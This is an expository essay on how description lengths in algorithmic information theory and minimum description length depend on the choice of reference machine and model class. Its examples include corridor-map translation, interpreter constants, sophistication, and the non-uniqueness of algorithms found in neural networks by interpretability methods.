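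Some long-run predictions are the same on every reference machine. Müller proves that this is true for any property that a program can check and that an observation sequence can always go on having. If the property has held at every step so far, the chance that it holds at the next step approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. This takes longer on some machines than on others, so the theory does not determine the chance after, say, a hundred steps.

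The renaming problem disappears for the set of all universal priors. Exchanging all zeros and ones turns each machine's prior into the prior of another universal machine, so the set stays the same. Müller compares this to general relativity, where the laws don't depend on the coordinates used to label points in space and time.

He also connects the impossibility of finding one correct machine with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" as the colour of things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald observed before that date is also grue, so the evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". "Green" seems simpler, but a language whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". In the same way, a computable renaming can make either of two maps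 the simpler one.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) sets out a theory that follows the same rule. It justifies the rule by the practice of algorithmic information theory, where the theorems people prove hold for every universal machine.

Applied strictly to maps, the rule rejects almost every comparison. For any fixed list of maps and any ordering of them, some universal machine ranks their lengths in that order, so no comparison between two particular maps holds on every machine. Only claims about growing models hold on every machine. For example, a map given by a fixed rule eventually becomes shorter than nearly every arbitrary table, though the size at which this happens depends on the machine. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that followed the rule would have to keep both A and B. It could still pursue the goal "be in old cell 4", on which the maps agree, but it could not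 tell whether being in new cell 3 achieves the goal "be in old cell 3".

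## How large the constants are when they are measured

In 1965 Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, but the passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote from him contains no calculation. To put a number on an emulation length, someone has to write an interpreter and count its bits. The count is an upper bound, because a shorter interpreter may exist.

The count also depends on the alphabet. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff point out that each character of a program should count as the logarithm of the alphabet's size, because otherwise languages with large alphabets would look more concise than they are. A character from an eight-character alphabet takes three bits, and an ASCII character takes seven.

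### One LISP constant in three drafts

In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin (1994) built a reference machine whose programs people could write and run, so that he could give specific values for the constants in his theorems. The machine uses a small version of LISP, a programming language whose programs are nested lists. Each program is a LISP expression in seven-bit characters, followed by any binary data the expression needs to read.

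One of Chaitin's theorems is K(x) ≤ 2|x| + c, where |x| is the number of bits in x. The program used to prove it reads its data two bits at a time. If the two bits are equal, it outputs one of them and continues, and if they differ, it stops. The data for 0101 are therefore 00 11 00 11 01. In terms of the invariance theorem, c is the length of an interpreter for a very simple machine that reads doubled bits. Chaitin's bound omits the two bits of data in the closing pair.

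The value of c is 469 in the draft of 7 July 1994, 168 in Chaitin's draft of 17 July and 140 in his draft of 19 July. The method is the same each time, but the program shrinks from 67 characters to 24 and then to 20. On 7 July the machine required a pair of parentheses around every use of a function. By 17 July a program could omit the parentheses around built-in functions, which always take a fixed number of arguments. By 19 July it could also omit them around functions it had defined itself, which removed two more pairs, or 28 bits.

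| What the program does | 7 July | 17 July | 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a string from doubled bits | 469 | 168 | 140 |
| Prints a string after reading its length | 1,148 | 525 | 441 |
| Joins the outputs of two programs | 140 | 56 | 56 |

The changes in punctuation are enough to reverse a comparison. An arbitrary map from 250 new cells to four old ones is a table of 500 bits. One way to print it is to double every bit, and another is to state the length first and then give the bits unchanged. If the program writes the length as a LISP list of binary digits, the totals are as follows.

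| Draft | Doubled bits | Length first | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | 1,471 | 1,746 | Doubled bits, by 275 |
| 17 July | 1,170 | 1,109 | Length first, by 61 |
| 19 July | 1,142 | 1,025 | Length first, by 117 |

Both methods print the same table, so the difference between them doesn't affect the choice of map here. But if the shortest programs for two maps differed in the same way, the map with the shorter program under the first draft of the machine would have the longer one under the last. Unlike the machines built to reverse a choice, these are ordinary ones that one person wrote within twelve days. Yet which of two simple programs is shorter depends on the machine, and the difference in their lengths shifts by hundreds of bits.

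For the five-cell corridor, maps A and B tie on all three machines. On the last machine, a program can print map A by quoting the list 12234, which takes eight characters, or 56 bits. Map B, the list 12334, also takes 56 bits. The first machine needs one more pair of parentheses, so both maps take 70 bits there.

### A universal machine in 232 bits

Much of the length of Chaitin's programs comes from their seven-bit characters. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) avoids characters by encoding lambda calculus directly in bits. Lambda calculus is a notation in which everything is a function, including numbers and lists. Its expressions are function definitions, applications of one expression to another, and variables. In Tromp's code, a definition starts with 00 and an application with 01. A variable is a row of 1s followed by a 0, and the number of 1s shows which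 of the surrounding definitions the variable belongs to. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010.

Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, prints a universal machine for this language, written in the language itself, that is 232 bits long. It works roughly like this:

- It reads the first bits of the input to find out which kind of expression comes next. A data bit is itself a function that selects one of two options, so reading a bit and branching on it are the same operation.
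- After 00, it decodes one expression and makes it the body of a function. After 01, it decodes two expressions in turn and applies the first to the second.
- After a 1, it counts the 1s up to the next 0 and uses the count to pick a value from the list of arguments supplied so far.
- Once the expression is complete, it applies the result to the rest of the input.

The machine has to call itself to decode nested expressions, so it receives a copy of itself as an argument. IOCCC's *2012/tromp* (2012), the page for Tromp's entry in a contest for obscure C programs, gives the same figure of 232 bits, and Tromp's own account still gave it in July 2024.

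The figure gives a rough value for K(U), which had no number in Leike and Hutter's bounds for their bad machines. If U is binary lambda calculus, K(U) is probably not much more than 232 bits, so Kolmogorov's range would include both a machine that makes AIXI follow a simple policy forever and the machine that reverses corridor maps before printing them.

A short self-interpreter does not show that a language is natural. *Combinator Golf*, a page on writing very short interpreters, discusses a relative of lambda calculus that builds every program from two basic functions, S and K. It asks why one should insist on those two, since adding others makes a smaller self-interpreter "too easy". In the extreme case, the built-in library is the whole machine. One can add a function that decodes a binary string and interprets it, which leaves the self-interpreter almost empty.

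Interpretation also takes time, but the extra time adds little to Levin's measure. The contest page gives running times for a program that prints prime numbers while running under several layers of self-interpretation. The third layer raised the time from 1.9 to 23.5 seconds and the fourth raised it to almost five minutes, a factor of about 12 each time. A factor of 12 adds less than four bits to the measure, while each layer adds 232 bits of program.

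### How a corridor map looks in binary lambda calculus

Tromp's encoding is simple enough that we can work out the length of a corridor map by hand. We write the map as a table of five two-bit entries, stored as a list of ten bits. Each place in the list takes eight bits of structure plus the code for its data bit. That code is seven bits for a 0 and six for a 1, because a 0 refers to the outer of two definitions and a 1 to the inner. The end of the list takes six more bits, and ignoring the input takes two.

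If the old cells are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 from the left, A and B each contain five 0s and five 1s, so both take 153 bits. Engineers often use a Gray code instead, in which neighbouring positions differ in only one bit, so the cells are numbered 00, 01, 11 and 10.

| Numbering of the old cells | Program for A | Program for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 153 | 153 |
| Gray code, counted from the left | 153 | 152 |
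| Gray code, counted from the right | 152 | 153 |

The one-bit gap arises because Tromp's encoding of 1 is shorter than his encoding of 0. Under the earlier goal, where one bit could decide the outcome, the numbering in the last row would keep the agent at the left end, and the numbering in the row above would make it walk. These are the lengths of particular programs, which nobody has shown to be the shortest, but they show that an ordinary language can produce a one-bit gap unrelated to the corridor.

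The length of a single map also differs by about a hundred bits between the two languages. A takes 56 bits in Chaitin's last draft and about 153 in Tromp's code. That difference affects A and B equally, so it cancels when we compare them.

Some constants that theorems ignore are large at this scale. The easier half of the chain rule bounds the description length of a pair by the length of its first part plus the length of its second part given the first, up to a constant. Tromp writes out a program for this half, and the constant is 657 bits. The other half requires running infinitely many programs in parallel, and he describes the method without giving a length. A rule that holds only to within 657 bits is of little use for two maps of about 150 bits.

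### Interpreters for other languages

An emulation length relates two different machines, so the most direct evidence is an interpreter for one language written in another. Brainfuck is a minimal language with eight commands, which move along a tape, change its cells, read and print characters, and repeat. The contest page lists a Brainfuck interpreter of 112 bytes, or 893 bits without the three bits of padding. Tromp's later account gives one of 829 bits. The interpreter became only 64 bits shorter over twelve years of attention, which suggests that the figure is not wildly above the minimum for this approach, although another approach might do better.

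Both interpreters use the version of Tromp's language that reads bytes instead of single bits. Even this change adds 123 bits to the universal machine. Written in the bit version, the universal machine for the byte version takes 355 bits, and the one for the bit version takes 232.

The Brainfuck interpreter in binary lambda calculus gives an upper bound on only one of the two emulation lengths for this pair. Tromp leaves the other interpreter, for binary lambda calculus in Brainfuck, "as an exercise for die-hard Brainfuck programmers". For C, we have Tromp's interpreter for binary lambda calculus, which is written in C and is 650 bytes (5,200 bits) long. We don't have a C interpreter written in binary lambda calculus, which would have to handle a far larger language.

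The emulation overhead also depends on how many bits we count per command. Brainfuck's eight commands need only three bits each, but the interpreter reads a whole byte for each one. If we count eight bits per command, emulation adds a constant 829 bits. If we count three, it adds another five bits per command, so a program of 200 commands takes 1,829 extra bits. Having the interpreter unpack three-bit commands would make the overhead constant again, but the unpacking routine would make the interpreter longer.

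Rich languages need much longer interpreters. LambdaLisp, an interpreter for a full-featured Lisp in binary lambda calculus, takes 163,654 bits by Tromp's count, well above the tens of thousands that Kolmogorov thought reasonable machines would avoid. Much of that length is probably avoidable, since LambdaLisp's author has accepted that a leaner way of handling lists would remove many bits. Most of the rest is presumably there because the language has many features. A designer who regards a modern programming language as a natural reference machine is choosing one with a large library built in.

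Whether Kolmogorov was right therefore depends on what counts as reasonable. Minimal languages differ by a few hundred bits, at least in the directions that people have written out, but languages that programmers use for real work can be thousands of bits away, or even more than a hundred thousand.

### Counting the outputs of small machines

Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and their colleagues took another approach that requires no interpreters. They ran a very large number of tiny machines and counted how often each string came out. A theorem of Leonid Levin states that if a universal machine fed random bits prints a string with probability p, then K of that string is the negative logarithm of p, up to a constant. The researchers used the frequencies among small machines in place of p.

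One study covered every Turing machine with five states and two symbols. The machine's instruction table has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. An entry can either write one of the two symbols and halt, or write a symbol, move left or right, and go to one of the five states. That gives 2 + 20 = 22 choices per entry and 22¹⁰, or about 26.6 trillion, machines. Symmetries reduced the number that had to be run to about 9.7 trillion. The results cover every string of up to 11 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits. Another comparison, of small Turing machines with cellular automata and tag systems, two other simple models of computation, found correlated output frequencies.

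The range is wide enough to matter for the corridor. If we write a 1 for each pair of neighbouring new cells that a map merges and a 0 for each pair that it keeps apart, A is 0100 and B is 0010, which are mirror images. For every Turing machine, there is another that moves left where the first moves right and prints the mirror image of its output. A count over all the machines therefore gives A and B the same frequency. Written as two-bit tables, A is 0001011011 and B is 0001101011. These are not mirror images, so the count could give either one the higher frequency.

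Agreement between models is evidence that rankings of short strings aren't completely arbitrary, but it's weaker evidence for a common ranking of maps. The models have similar designs, with a few simple rules that act on neighbouring cells and a tape read from end to end, so they could all favor repetitive strings for that reason. Müller's renaming argument applies here too, since permuting the outputs of one model gives a set of machines that is just as easy to enumerate but may rank strings very differently.

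Two models can also correlate highly and still often disagree about near-ties. Strings such as 00000000 are far more common than irregular ones in every model, and this alone raises the correlation. Choosing the shortest map depends on whether strings whose complexities differ by only a bit or two keep their order across models, which an overall correlation does not measure.

The method's estimates are also always below 45 bits. The highest possible estimate is for a string that only one of the 22¹⁰ machines prints, and it equals the logarithm of the number of machines that halt. Estimates near this limit are based on only a few machines. Researchers also have to stop machines that run too long, because no program can decide in general which ones will eventually halt. Larger machines would let the method reach longer strings, but the number of machines grows quickly, and with six states there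 are already 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion.

### How many errors fit inside a constant

The interpreters' lengths can be compared with the 50 bits needed to change one arbitrary entry in the trillion-state map considered earlier. For each interpreter, the table shows how many such changes one can describe in the same number of bits, when their order does not matter.

| Program | Bits | Arbitrary changes to the map |
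|---|---|---|
| Doubled-bit interpreter, Chaitin's last draft | 140 | 2 |
| Tromp's universal machine | 232 | 4 |
| Universal machine for the byte version | 355 | 7 |
| Brainfuck interpreter | 829 | 17 |
| LambdaLisp | 163,654 | about 4,000 |

If a designer moved from the byte version of Tromp's language to Brainfuck, the theorem would not guarantee that the correct map would still rank ahead of one with 17 arbitrary errors. Including the interpreter in the other direction would raise that number of errors.

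The two languages may still agree about such a map. A program with 17 exceptions has to list them in either language, and the list is unlikely to become 800 bits shorter by accident. Interpreter sizes give an upper bound on the disagreement between machines, and typical disagreements may be much smaller. In Chaitin's drafts, the gap between the doubled-bit program and the length-first program fell by 378 bits, from 679 to 301, as the punctuation changed. But both programs are short, so this is little evidence about long lists of exceptions.

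Interpreters in both directions would still give an upper bound on the threshold. It would then be hard to prove that a gap exceeds the threshold, because that requires a lower bound on the length of the rival map. Chaitin's limit on such proofs has an explicit constant on his LISP machine. On the 7 July version, a formal theory with a complexity of N bits cannot prove that any particular object has a complexity above N + 2,359 bits. On the 19 July version, the limit is N + 994 bits.

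## How the choice of map class changes the shortest two-part code

Interpreter sizes limit how much description lengths can differ between two universal languages, because a universal language can express any computable map. People who calculate description lengths usually work with a map class, a narrower family of maps with parameters that single out one member. All lookup tables form a class, and so do all maps that merge one pair of neighbouring cells. No interpreter limits the difference in description length between two such classes, as even the corridor with one extra cell shows.

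### Four codes for the corridor maps

A lookup table takes 10 bits for either A = (1,2,2,3,4) or B = (1,2,3,3,4). A code that names the merged pair of neighbouring cells takes two bits for either, so A and B tie under both codes.

A code that starts from a rule and lists exceptions breaks the tie. Let the rule copy each new cell's number, capped at 4 because the old corridor has only four cells. It gives (1,2,3,4,4). If we number the cells from the left, B departs from the rule only at new cell 4, while A departs from it at new cells 3 and 4. An exception names one of five new cells and one of four old ones, which takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. So B is 4.3 bits shorter, and the prior odds favor it by 20 to 1. (A complete code also has to mark where the list ends. That costs A one more bit than B, and A saves the bit again because the order of its two exceptions doesn't matter.)

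If we number both corridors from the right, A has one exception and B has two, so the odds favor A by 20 to 1. If the code uses one bit to specify the direction of numbering, we can choose whichever direction gives the shorter code for each map, and A and B tie again.

| Code | Bits for A | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 10 | 10 |
| Merged pair of neighbours | 2 | 2 |
| Capped copy, numbered from the left | 8.6 | 4.3 |
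| Capped copy, numbered from the right | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Capped copy with a bit for the direction | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The copying rule makes sense for an agent that believes somebody added the extra cell at the right-hand end, since the old numbers would then carry over. The 4.3 bits come from that belief, which nothing in the example supports.

### Paying for the errors

These lengths leave out the corrections that a two-part code also needs. For A or B, the code has to identify which two transitions are wrong, out of 45 possible pairs, and specify which of the three other old cells is right for each. That makes 45 × 9 = 405 possibilities, or 8.7 bits, in addition to the bits that give the number of errors.

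The bare rule (1,2,3,4,4) gets one transition and one observation wrong, and correcting them takes log₂(30 × 10), or 8.2 bits.

| Code for the map | A | B | Bare rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.2 |
| Merged pair of neighbours | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| Capped copy, numbered from the left | 17.3 | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The bare rule has the lowest total in every row, by half a bit in the first two and by almost five bits in the third. It also changes the goal that A and B agree on. "Be in old cell 4" now covers new cells 4 and 5, which includes the reading that de Blanc thought was a stretch. His score for the bare rule is infinite because the rule gives probability zero to what the agent sees at new cell 4. A two-part code adds only three bits for the same mistake, unless the designer assigns more bits to wrong observations than to wrong transitions. So the designer has to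 choose how many bits each kind of error adds, as well as the map class.

### Why the invariance theorem gives no protection

In the five-cell corridor, the classes differ by only a few bits. Suppose instead that the old corridor has 1,000 cells and the new one has 1,001. One map merges new cells 400 and 401, and the other merges new cells 600 and 601. Naming the merged pair takes about 10 bits for either map. Under the copying rule, every cell from the merged pair up to the cap needs an exception, so the first map needs 600 exceptions and the second needs 400. Each exception now takes about 20 bits, so the second map's code is about 4,000 bits shorter. In a corridor ten times as long, with the merged pairs at proportional positions, the gap is more than ten times as large.

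The invariance theorem needs an interpreter, and a list of exceptions can't contain one, so no constant bounds the difference in length between the copying code and the pair code. A universal language would describe the same maps much more briefly than the copying code does, since "subtract one from here on" covers hundreds of exceptions at once. Adding that phrase to the copying code would nearly restore the tie. But a designer who keeps adding phrases approaches a universal language, whose code lengths are uncomputable and depend on the machine.

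### Maps with real-valued parameters

De Blanc's map is stochastic, so its class has real-valued parameters. Each of the five new cells has a probability distribution over four old cells, which takes three free numbers per cell. Stating all 15 to three decimals would take about 150 bits, compared with 10 for a deterministic table. Most of that precision is wasted on entries equal to 0 or 1, and the middle cell's 0.503 is hardly different from one half. The designer of a code therefore has to choose how precisely to state each parameter.

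Consider one parameter θ, the probability that the middle cell counts as old cell 3 and not as old cell 2. Suppose a designer has classified n visits to that cell as one or the other. A grid of values for θ with spacing d costs log₂(1/d) bits to point into. A wider grid is cheaper, but the rounded value then fits the record less well, and the average loss is about nd²/(24 ln 2 · θ(1 − θ)) bits. The sum of the two is smallest at

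d = √(12θ(1 − θ)/n).

With θ near one half, the best grid spacing is 0.17 for 100 visits, so six grid points are enough, and 0.017 for 10,000 visits. In both cases the total is within a tenth of a bit of ½ log₂ n. Each further parameter adds about as many bits, so a class with k parameters needs roughly (k/2) log₂ n bits. For de Blanc's 15 numbers and 1,000 observations, that is about 75 bits.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed as a practical counterpart to Kolmogorov complexity, usually counts the length of the model's description as well as the data's. Peter Grünwald's standard example is a polynomial curve. The seminar notes *Grünwald 2004 (part 2)* quote his point that a higher degree and finer precision both lengthen the description of the polynomial, while a better fit shortens the description of the data.

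The fitted parameter adds ½ log₂ n bits to the code, so including it shortens the total only after enough visits. Suppose the designer has assigned 60% of visits to old cell 3. A map with θ fixed at one half uses 1 bit per visit, and a map with the fitted value uses 0.971 bits. The total saving, at 0.029 bits per visit, exceeds ½ log₂ n after about 120 visits. Before that, the shortest two-part code uses the simpler class even though its map is wrong.

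### A change of coordinates moves the grid

The formula (k/2) log₂ n leaves out a constant that depends on how the designer writes the parameters. The designer can use the probability θ or its square, θ², which is the chance that two independent visits to the middle cell both count as old cell 3. Each determines the other, so both choices describe the same maps. But a grid evenly spaced in θ² has wider gaps between small values of θ than between large ones.

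Suppose we state θ to within 0.02 for two maps, one close to A (θ = 0.05) and one close to B (θ = 0.95). Specifying an interval of width w on the scale from 0 to 1 takes log₂(1/w) bits.

| Coordinate | Map close to A | Map close to B |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| θ² | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| (1 − θ)² | 3.7 | 8.0 |

The gap of about 4.2 bits gives odds of 19 to 1, and the two squared coordinates favor opposite maps. Greater precision doesn't shrink the gap, because it adds the same number of bits to both maps. The gap also grows with the number of parameters, so if 15 parameters each contributed about 4.2 bits in the same direction, the total would be 64 bits. Someone who counts parameters honestly can therefore still produce odds of more than a quintillion to one through the choice of coordinates.

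### Normalised maximum likelihood

Rissanen's remedy is a code that never states the parameters. For every record that could have occurred, it finds the member of the class that fits that record best and takes the probability that this member gives it. These probabilities add up to more than 1, because each record gets its own favourite. Dividing by their sum turns them into a proper code:

P(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ P(y | θ̂(y)),

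where θ̂(x) is the best-fitting parameter for the record x and the sum runs over all records y of the same length. The description of x then takes as many bits as the best member needs, plus the logarithm of the sum, which is the same for every record.

Two visits to the middle cell can produce four records. If both visits get the same classification, the best-fitting map gives the record probability 1. If they differ, the best θ is 1/2 and the probability is 1/4. These four probabilities sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 2.5, so the class adds log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.3 bits to the code length. For 100 visits it adds 3.7 bits, close to the 3.3 from the formula above. Replacing θ with θ² or any equivalent parameter doesn't change these figures, because the best-fitting map is the same in any coordinates.

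The choice of class still affects which description is shortest. For example, a designer could compare the class of all values of θ with a class of three maps, in which θ is 0, one half or 1. Using the smaller class adds log₂ 3, or 1.6, bits to the description. If the designer assigned 58 of 100 visits to old cell 3, the three-map class gives the shorter description, by 0.3 bits. At 60 visits, the full class is shorter by 0.8 bits. Both calculations use normalised maximum likelihood correctly, and the answer depends on which classes the designer thought to compare. Some classes, such as normal distributions with an unrestricted mean, have an infinite sum, so the designer has to limit the range of the parameter by hand.

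This method still leaves maps A and B tied. It gives every map in a class the same code length, so within the class of merged pairs the total lengths differ only through the errors, which are equal for A and B. Preferring simple maps requires several classes of increasing size, such as maps with no exceptions, one exception and two exceptions to a rule. If the copying rule is numbered from the left, B then belongs to a smaller class than A, which brings back the rule's bias toward B.

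### Separating structure from noise

One could try to avoid this by letting the object itself determine which part of its description is structure. If a map consists of a rule and a list of accidents, a designer might compare only the rules and disregard the accidents. Kolmogorov suggested how to draw the line in a talk in Tallinn in the early 1970s. He described an object x by first describing a finite set S that contains it and then giving x's position in S, which takes log₂|S| bits. His structure function, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines it, is

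h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α },

the fewest bits that remain for the second part when the first part may take at most α bits.

Let x be a map from 1,000 new states to two old ones that sends 250 states, in no particular pattern, to the second old state. The set of all tables from the new states to the old ones takes few bits to describe, and picking x out of it takes 1,000 bits. The set of tables with exactly 250 entries for the second state takes about ten more bits to describe, but picking out x then takes only 806. Narrowing the set further helps little, because each extra bit of description saves at most about one bit in picking out x. The set that contains only x needs no bits for that step, but its description is as long as that of x itself. On Kolmogorov's account, the structure of this map is the number 250, and which 250 states go to the second old state is noise.

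Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a version for probability distributions. Among all distributions P for which K(P) − log₂ P(D) is approximately K(D), where D is the data, it selects the one with the smallest K(P). The theory doesn't specify how many bits "approximately" allows, so a near-tie between models affects the result directly.

Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan worked out a similar idea and called the length of the structural part the *sophistication* of the object. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes a definition that states the allowance as c extra bits. A random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because the description of its structure is empty. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) defines sophistication as the lowest complexity of any computable function that gives a two-part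 description within some precision of the shortest. Paul Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* uses total functions, which give an output for every input, and shows that some objects contain only meaningful information.

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) starts from the same problem, that K does not distinguish elaborate organisation from randomness, and also measures structure with two-part codes over a chosen model class.

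### Two problems with sophistication

In *Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015), Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argue that many of these proposals are unsound and that no objective measure may exist. They require a measure to capture structural information, have no upper limit, and change only slightly when the reference machine changes. Their slides, *The problem of Sophistication*, show how the proposals fail.

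A simple version of the two-part code takes the index at the start of a universal machine's program as the structure. This fails because the machine may encode indices wastefully, for instance by writing the number i as 2^i zeros. A model that normally takes 400 bits to describe would then need an index too long to store in the observable universe. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem because the wasteful machine can run an efficient one and let it do the rest.

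If each model is measured by its own Kolmogorov complexity, changing the reference machine changes every model's size by at most a constant. But the selected model can still depend on the machine when selection uses a cut-off. Sophistication considers all two-part descriptions within c bits of the shortest and takes the one with the smallest model. A shift of a few bits can move a description across the cut-off, and the next candidate's model may be a very different size.

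The first problem Bloem and colleagues describe is underfitting, in which structure ends up in the noise. A universal machine can serve as the model, with the shortest program for x as the remaining information. The total length is then within a constant of K(x), so on some reference machines this description always qualifies, and every object gets the same small sophistication. The usual response is to allow only total functions as models, which excludes universal machines. Bloem and colleagues counter this with a machine that limits each program's running time using the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. This machine always halts, and within any practical time it does everything a universal machine does. On some reference machines it is the chosen model for every normal object. Only information that would take longer than the lifetime of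 the universe to unpack then counts as structure.

Overfitting is the opposite failure. The set that contains only x is always an available model, and it puts all of x in the structural part. Bloem and colleagues show that, for any constant we choose, some reference machine adds that many bits to every other kind of model. Suppose a map takes 1,000 bits to describe if the model is the map itself, and 1,005 bits if the model is a 200-bit rule followed by 805 bits of exceptions. If we accept descriptions within c = 10 bits of the shortest, both qualify, and the sophistication is 200 bits, the length of the smaller model. A machine that adds 20 bits to every model except single-object sets raises the second total to 1,025 bits, so only the first description qualifies and the sophistication becomes 1,000 bits.

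### What can be said in defence

The example also suggests a defence, which is to treat sophistication as a curve that depends on c and not as a single number. Write S_U(x; c) for the smallest model within c bits of the shortest description on machine U. If two machines differ by at most k bits on every model and on every total, then

S_V(x; c + 2k) ≤ S_U(x; c) + k.

So the curves on the two machines are shifted copies of each other, to within these constants. In the example k is 20, and an allowance of 50 bits on the second machine restores the rule, now at 220 bits. The older theory already worked with whole curves. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, relate the best fit, the least remaining randomness and the shortest two-part code at every level of model complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*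 that minimising code length always, not just with high probability, separates the model from accidental information.

These results hold up to constants or logarithmic terms, so they are more useful for a long record than for a map of a few hundred bits. There is also a limit on how far c can be raised, because the time-limited universal machine, a trivial model, becomes a candidate once c exceeds the length of its description. That description has to include an interpreter and a timer, and Tromp's interpreter for his own language takes 232 bits. To protect against overfitting, c has to exceed the constants by which description lengths differ between reasonable machines, and those constants are interpreter lengths too. It is therefore doubtful that any value of c is both large enough to make the choice of machine unimportant and small enough to exclude the trivial model.

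Epstein (2024) concludes in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* that two-part codes need restrictions like those of MDL. He proves that every string with little information about the halting sequence, the uncomputable list of which programs eventually stop, has a flat structure function. For such a string, a very simple model gives nearly the shortest total code length, and larger models improve on it little. Strings from ordinary physical or computational processes carry little information about the halting sequence, so two-part codes without restrictions capture almost no structure in them.

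If so, what counts as structure depends on the restriction. In the class of merged pairs, B has no exceptions, and its structure is the position of the pair. Under the rule of copying from the left, the entry for new cell 4 is an accident. Bloem and colleagues call the search for an unambiguous line between structure and accident a lost cause, though they say that their arguments for this broader claim are informal and that they would be happy to be proved wrong.

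### Which algorithm does a network implement?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability face the same choice of map class in experiments. They try to explain a trained neural network by a simpler algorithm that tracks its internal steps. This requires a map from the network's states (lists of neuron activations) to the states of the algorithm's variables. As with de Blanc's maps, translating a state and computing a step should give the same result in either order.

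Researchers test a candidate map by intervention. They run the network on one input, replace the activity that supposedly encodes a variable with the activity from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The fraction of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. An accuracy of 1 means that the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction for every swap tested.

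Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They used two search strategies:

- They started from the network, looked for a circuit (a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself), and then interpreted its neurons as logic gates. Many circuits had zero error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations.
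- They started from an algorithm and searched all subsets of neurons for places where its variables could be. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both reached an accuracy of 1, each in several places.

The test therefore can't show which algorithm the network uses or where. Which one a length penalty favors depends on the permitted gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, and not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". With AND, OR and NOT gates, the first takes four gates and the second five. If "a without b" and "not both" are also single gates, each algorithm takes three. If XOR is itself a gate, one gate is enough, so neither algorithm is the shortest.

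Méloux and colleagues allow explanations that aren't unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets an engineer control it, or demand one that passes several different kinds of test. The first option works for controlling behaviour the researchers have tested, but not for goal translation, where two maps may agree on every test and still assign different utilities to a state nobody has visited.

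### Letting the map do the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, varied the map class directly. Their maps work in two steps. An alignment map first rearranges each layer's activations into an equally long list of new variables, in a way that one can undo, and each variable of the algorithm then reads its own share of the list. To intervene, they change one share and convert the list back into activations. The alignment map may come from one of three nested classes, which correspond to three hypotheses about how networks store information:

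| Hypothesis | Permitted alignment map |
|---|---|
| Individual neurons carry the information | Leaves the activations as they are |
| Linear subspaces carry it | Any linear rearrangement |
| Arbitrary curved subsets may carry it | Any reversible function |

Most published work uses linear maps. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of a valid abstraction doesn't require linearity, and they prove that without this restriction, under certain assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that the layers can still produce every possible output. Roughly, the activations then contain the whole input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from them and, when a variable is altered, choose activations that make the network produce the required output.

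Their experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice. They repeated earlier tests in which a network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the first layer had been the easiest to align with the proposed algorithms. That pattern vanished with more powerful maps. Non-linear maps reached an accuracy above 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

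They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from training. The task was completing sentences such as "When Anna and Paul left the shop, Paul gave a drink to", where the right answer is Anna. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, and they also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model contains the algorithm, because the map was trained on the interventions and could supply whatever computation the model lacked.

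As training went on, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, which gives some support to using length as a criterion. If complexity were only an artefact of the map class, there would be little reason for it to fall as a model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless find no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

A two-part code weighs the bits needed to describe a map against the bits the map saves in describing the outcomes. Take a layer of 512 neurons and 10,000 interventions with two possible outcomes each. Listing the outcomes without a map takes at most 10,000 bits. A linear map that reads a variable from one direction in the layer has 511 free numbers, which take about 3,400 bits by the (k/2) log₂ n rule. If this map predicts every outcome, the total code is shorter than the list. A non-linear map with 100,000 weights takes about 660,000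 bits by the same rule, although the rule is only a rough guide when there are more weights than observations. The code would reject this map, which is the desired result for an untrained network.

This result holds only while the experiment is small. If the same non-linear map kept predicting every outcome, then after about a million interventions it would save more bits than it takes to describe, whether or not the network had been trained. Counting weights also makes the result depend on the choice of architecture, because two architectures can express the same function with different numbers of weights, just as the copying code and the pair code needed different numbers of bits for the same corridor map.

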